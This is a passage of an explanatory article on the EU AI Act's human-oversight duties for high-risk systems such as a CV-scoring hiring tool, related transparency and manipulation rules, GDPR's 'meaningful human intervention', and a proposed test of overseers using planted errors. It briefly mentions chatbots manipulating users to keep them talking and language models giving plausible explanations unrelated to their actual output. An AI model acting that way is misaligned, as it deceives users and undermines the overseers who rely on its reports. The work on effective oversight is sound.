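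Article 14 doesn't apply to either group yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will apply to the Annex III group from 2 December 2027 and to the Annex I group from 2 August 2028. If a model of system was on the market before the relevant date, companies can generally keep selling it without meeting the requirements until they significantly change its design. The European Commission can limit the requirements for some products if other product laws give equal protection.

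Article 14 usually doesn't cover a general chatbot, because coverage depends mainly on the purpose the developer intends, and neither list includes drafting emails or answering everyday questions. The same goes for most coding and spreadsheet agents. But a company that builds the same language model into a tool for ranking job applicants would normally have to comply.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

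Suppose an employer uses such a tool to score each applicant out of 100. Article 14 requires the tool's developer to design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The article lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to meeting these requirements.

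First, the recruiter has to understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The interface would have to show how often the tool's scores are wrong and for which kinds of applicant. It would also need to flag unusual cases, such as a CV in a language the developer never tested, because a warning in the manual wouldn't help the recruiter spot that CV among 300 others.

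The recruiter must also remain aware of automation bias. The simplest measure would be a notice that scores can be wrong, but it probably wouldn't help much, since developers who knew about the risks of agents were no more careful when approving the agents' actions. AESIA recommends training and a practice mode with deliberate errors.

Users next have to interpret the output. A score of 62 could be a rank, a probability of success or a measure of how well the CV matches the advertisement, so the interface has to explain which it is and show the evidence behind it. AESIA also suggests counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result, such as another year of experience. The software should calculate these by scoring an altered application, because a language model asked for an explanation may give one that sounds right but is unrelated to the score.

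Fourth, the recruiter must be able to ignore, override or reverse the tool's output. The interface therefore needs a way to set the score aside and to reopen a rejection, preferably before the applicant hears about it. AESIA wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's decision. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that operators must also be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. An interface can't provide that protection, and an override button is of little use if the recruiter's manager complains about every override.

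Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene or stop the system with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt "in a safe state". Here that would mean leaving unfinished applications for a person to decide, because rejecting them by default would cause the harm that the button should prevent.

AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, because the harm may be hard to reverse. This conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' warning about approving every action. AESIA's concern is justified for a rejected job applicant, whose application may never be reconsidered. But a recruiter who confirms 400 scores a day may not review any of them properly, so the employer would also have to limit how many cases each person reviews.

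### Rules that do reach chatbots

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Amershi and colleagues had dropped this idea in 2019 as too specific. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the amendments left unchanged (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do this. These rules help people know where an answer came from, but they don't help them check whether it is right.

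Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that offers friendship to keep a user talking, or recommends its developer's products, would often fall below that threshold.

The 2026 amendments added a ban that closely fits the Grok case, covering AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers can break the ban without intending this use if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and they haven't taken reasonable precautions. The European Union lists refusal training, output filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse as possible precautions.

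Data protection law can also apply if an organisation uses a chatbot to make decisions about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has special rules for decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains that a decision falls outside this category if a person intervenes meaningfully. Clicking a button may not count as meaningful intervention. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes two applicants. One succeeds after a manager weighs up their answers, while a manager rejects the other with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision clearly has meaningful human involvement.

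### How could a regulator test oversight?

Article 14 doesn't state how many bad scores a recruiter has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, and that tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments. The amended Act requires employers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

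Checklists are more common so far. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) offers one that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight of automated decisions. According to DLA Piper, it includes questions about training, logs, performance indicators and the authority to override. These are worth having, but an institution could have all of them and still employ reviewers who approve nearly everything.

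Two regulators go further and suggest planting errors. In AESIA's "forced error" mode, the tool deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, and the organisation checks whether its staff notice. AESIA allows this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. *Human review*, audit guidance from the British regulator ICO, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which reviewers get deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Neither regulator sets a pass mark. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight could include one, but it was still in development when AESIA published its guide in December 2025.

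A workable test could build on AESIA's idea. The people who will use the tool would review realistic cases, some with planted errors, without knowing which. The tester would then calculate:

oversight score = (planted errors caught / all planted errors) − (correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs)

Someone who approves everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores about zero. Participants in He and colleagues' study distrusted 14% of flawed plans and 13% of correct ones, so they would have scored 0.01.

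To find out whether the interface helps, the tester would give a second group the same cases without the interface's explanations and warnings. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, and some should come late in a session, when attention has faded. Someone other than the developer should choose the errors, since a developer could easily pass the test by planting obvious mistakes.

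Such a test needs many cases. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 93%, or somewhat wider if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses. Planted errors should also be rare, as errors are in real work. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, 200 errors require 20,000 cases, or about 167 hours of reviewing at 30 seconds each. A large developer could run such a test for a hiring tool, but a small one might need a shorter test with more frequent errors, which would probably make reviewers look better than they are.

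The pass mark for reviewers should depend on how much harm a missed error could do, so it should be much higher for insulin doses than for meeting summaries. If reviewers can't reach it even with a good interface, the developer shouldn't rely on them as the main safeguard and would have to restrict what the system can do.
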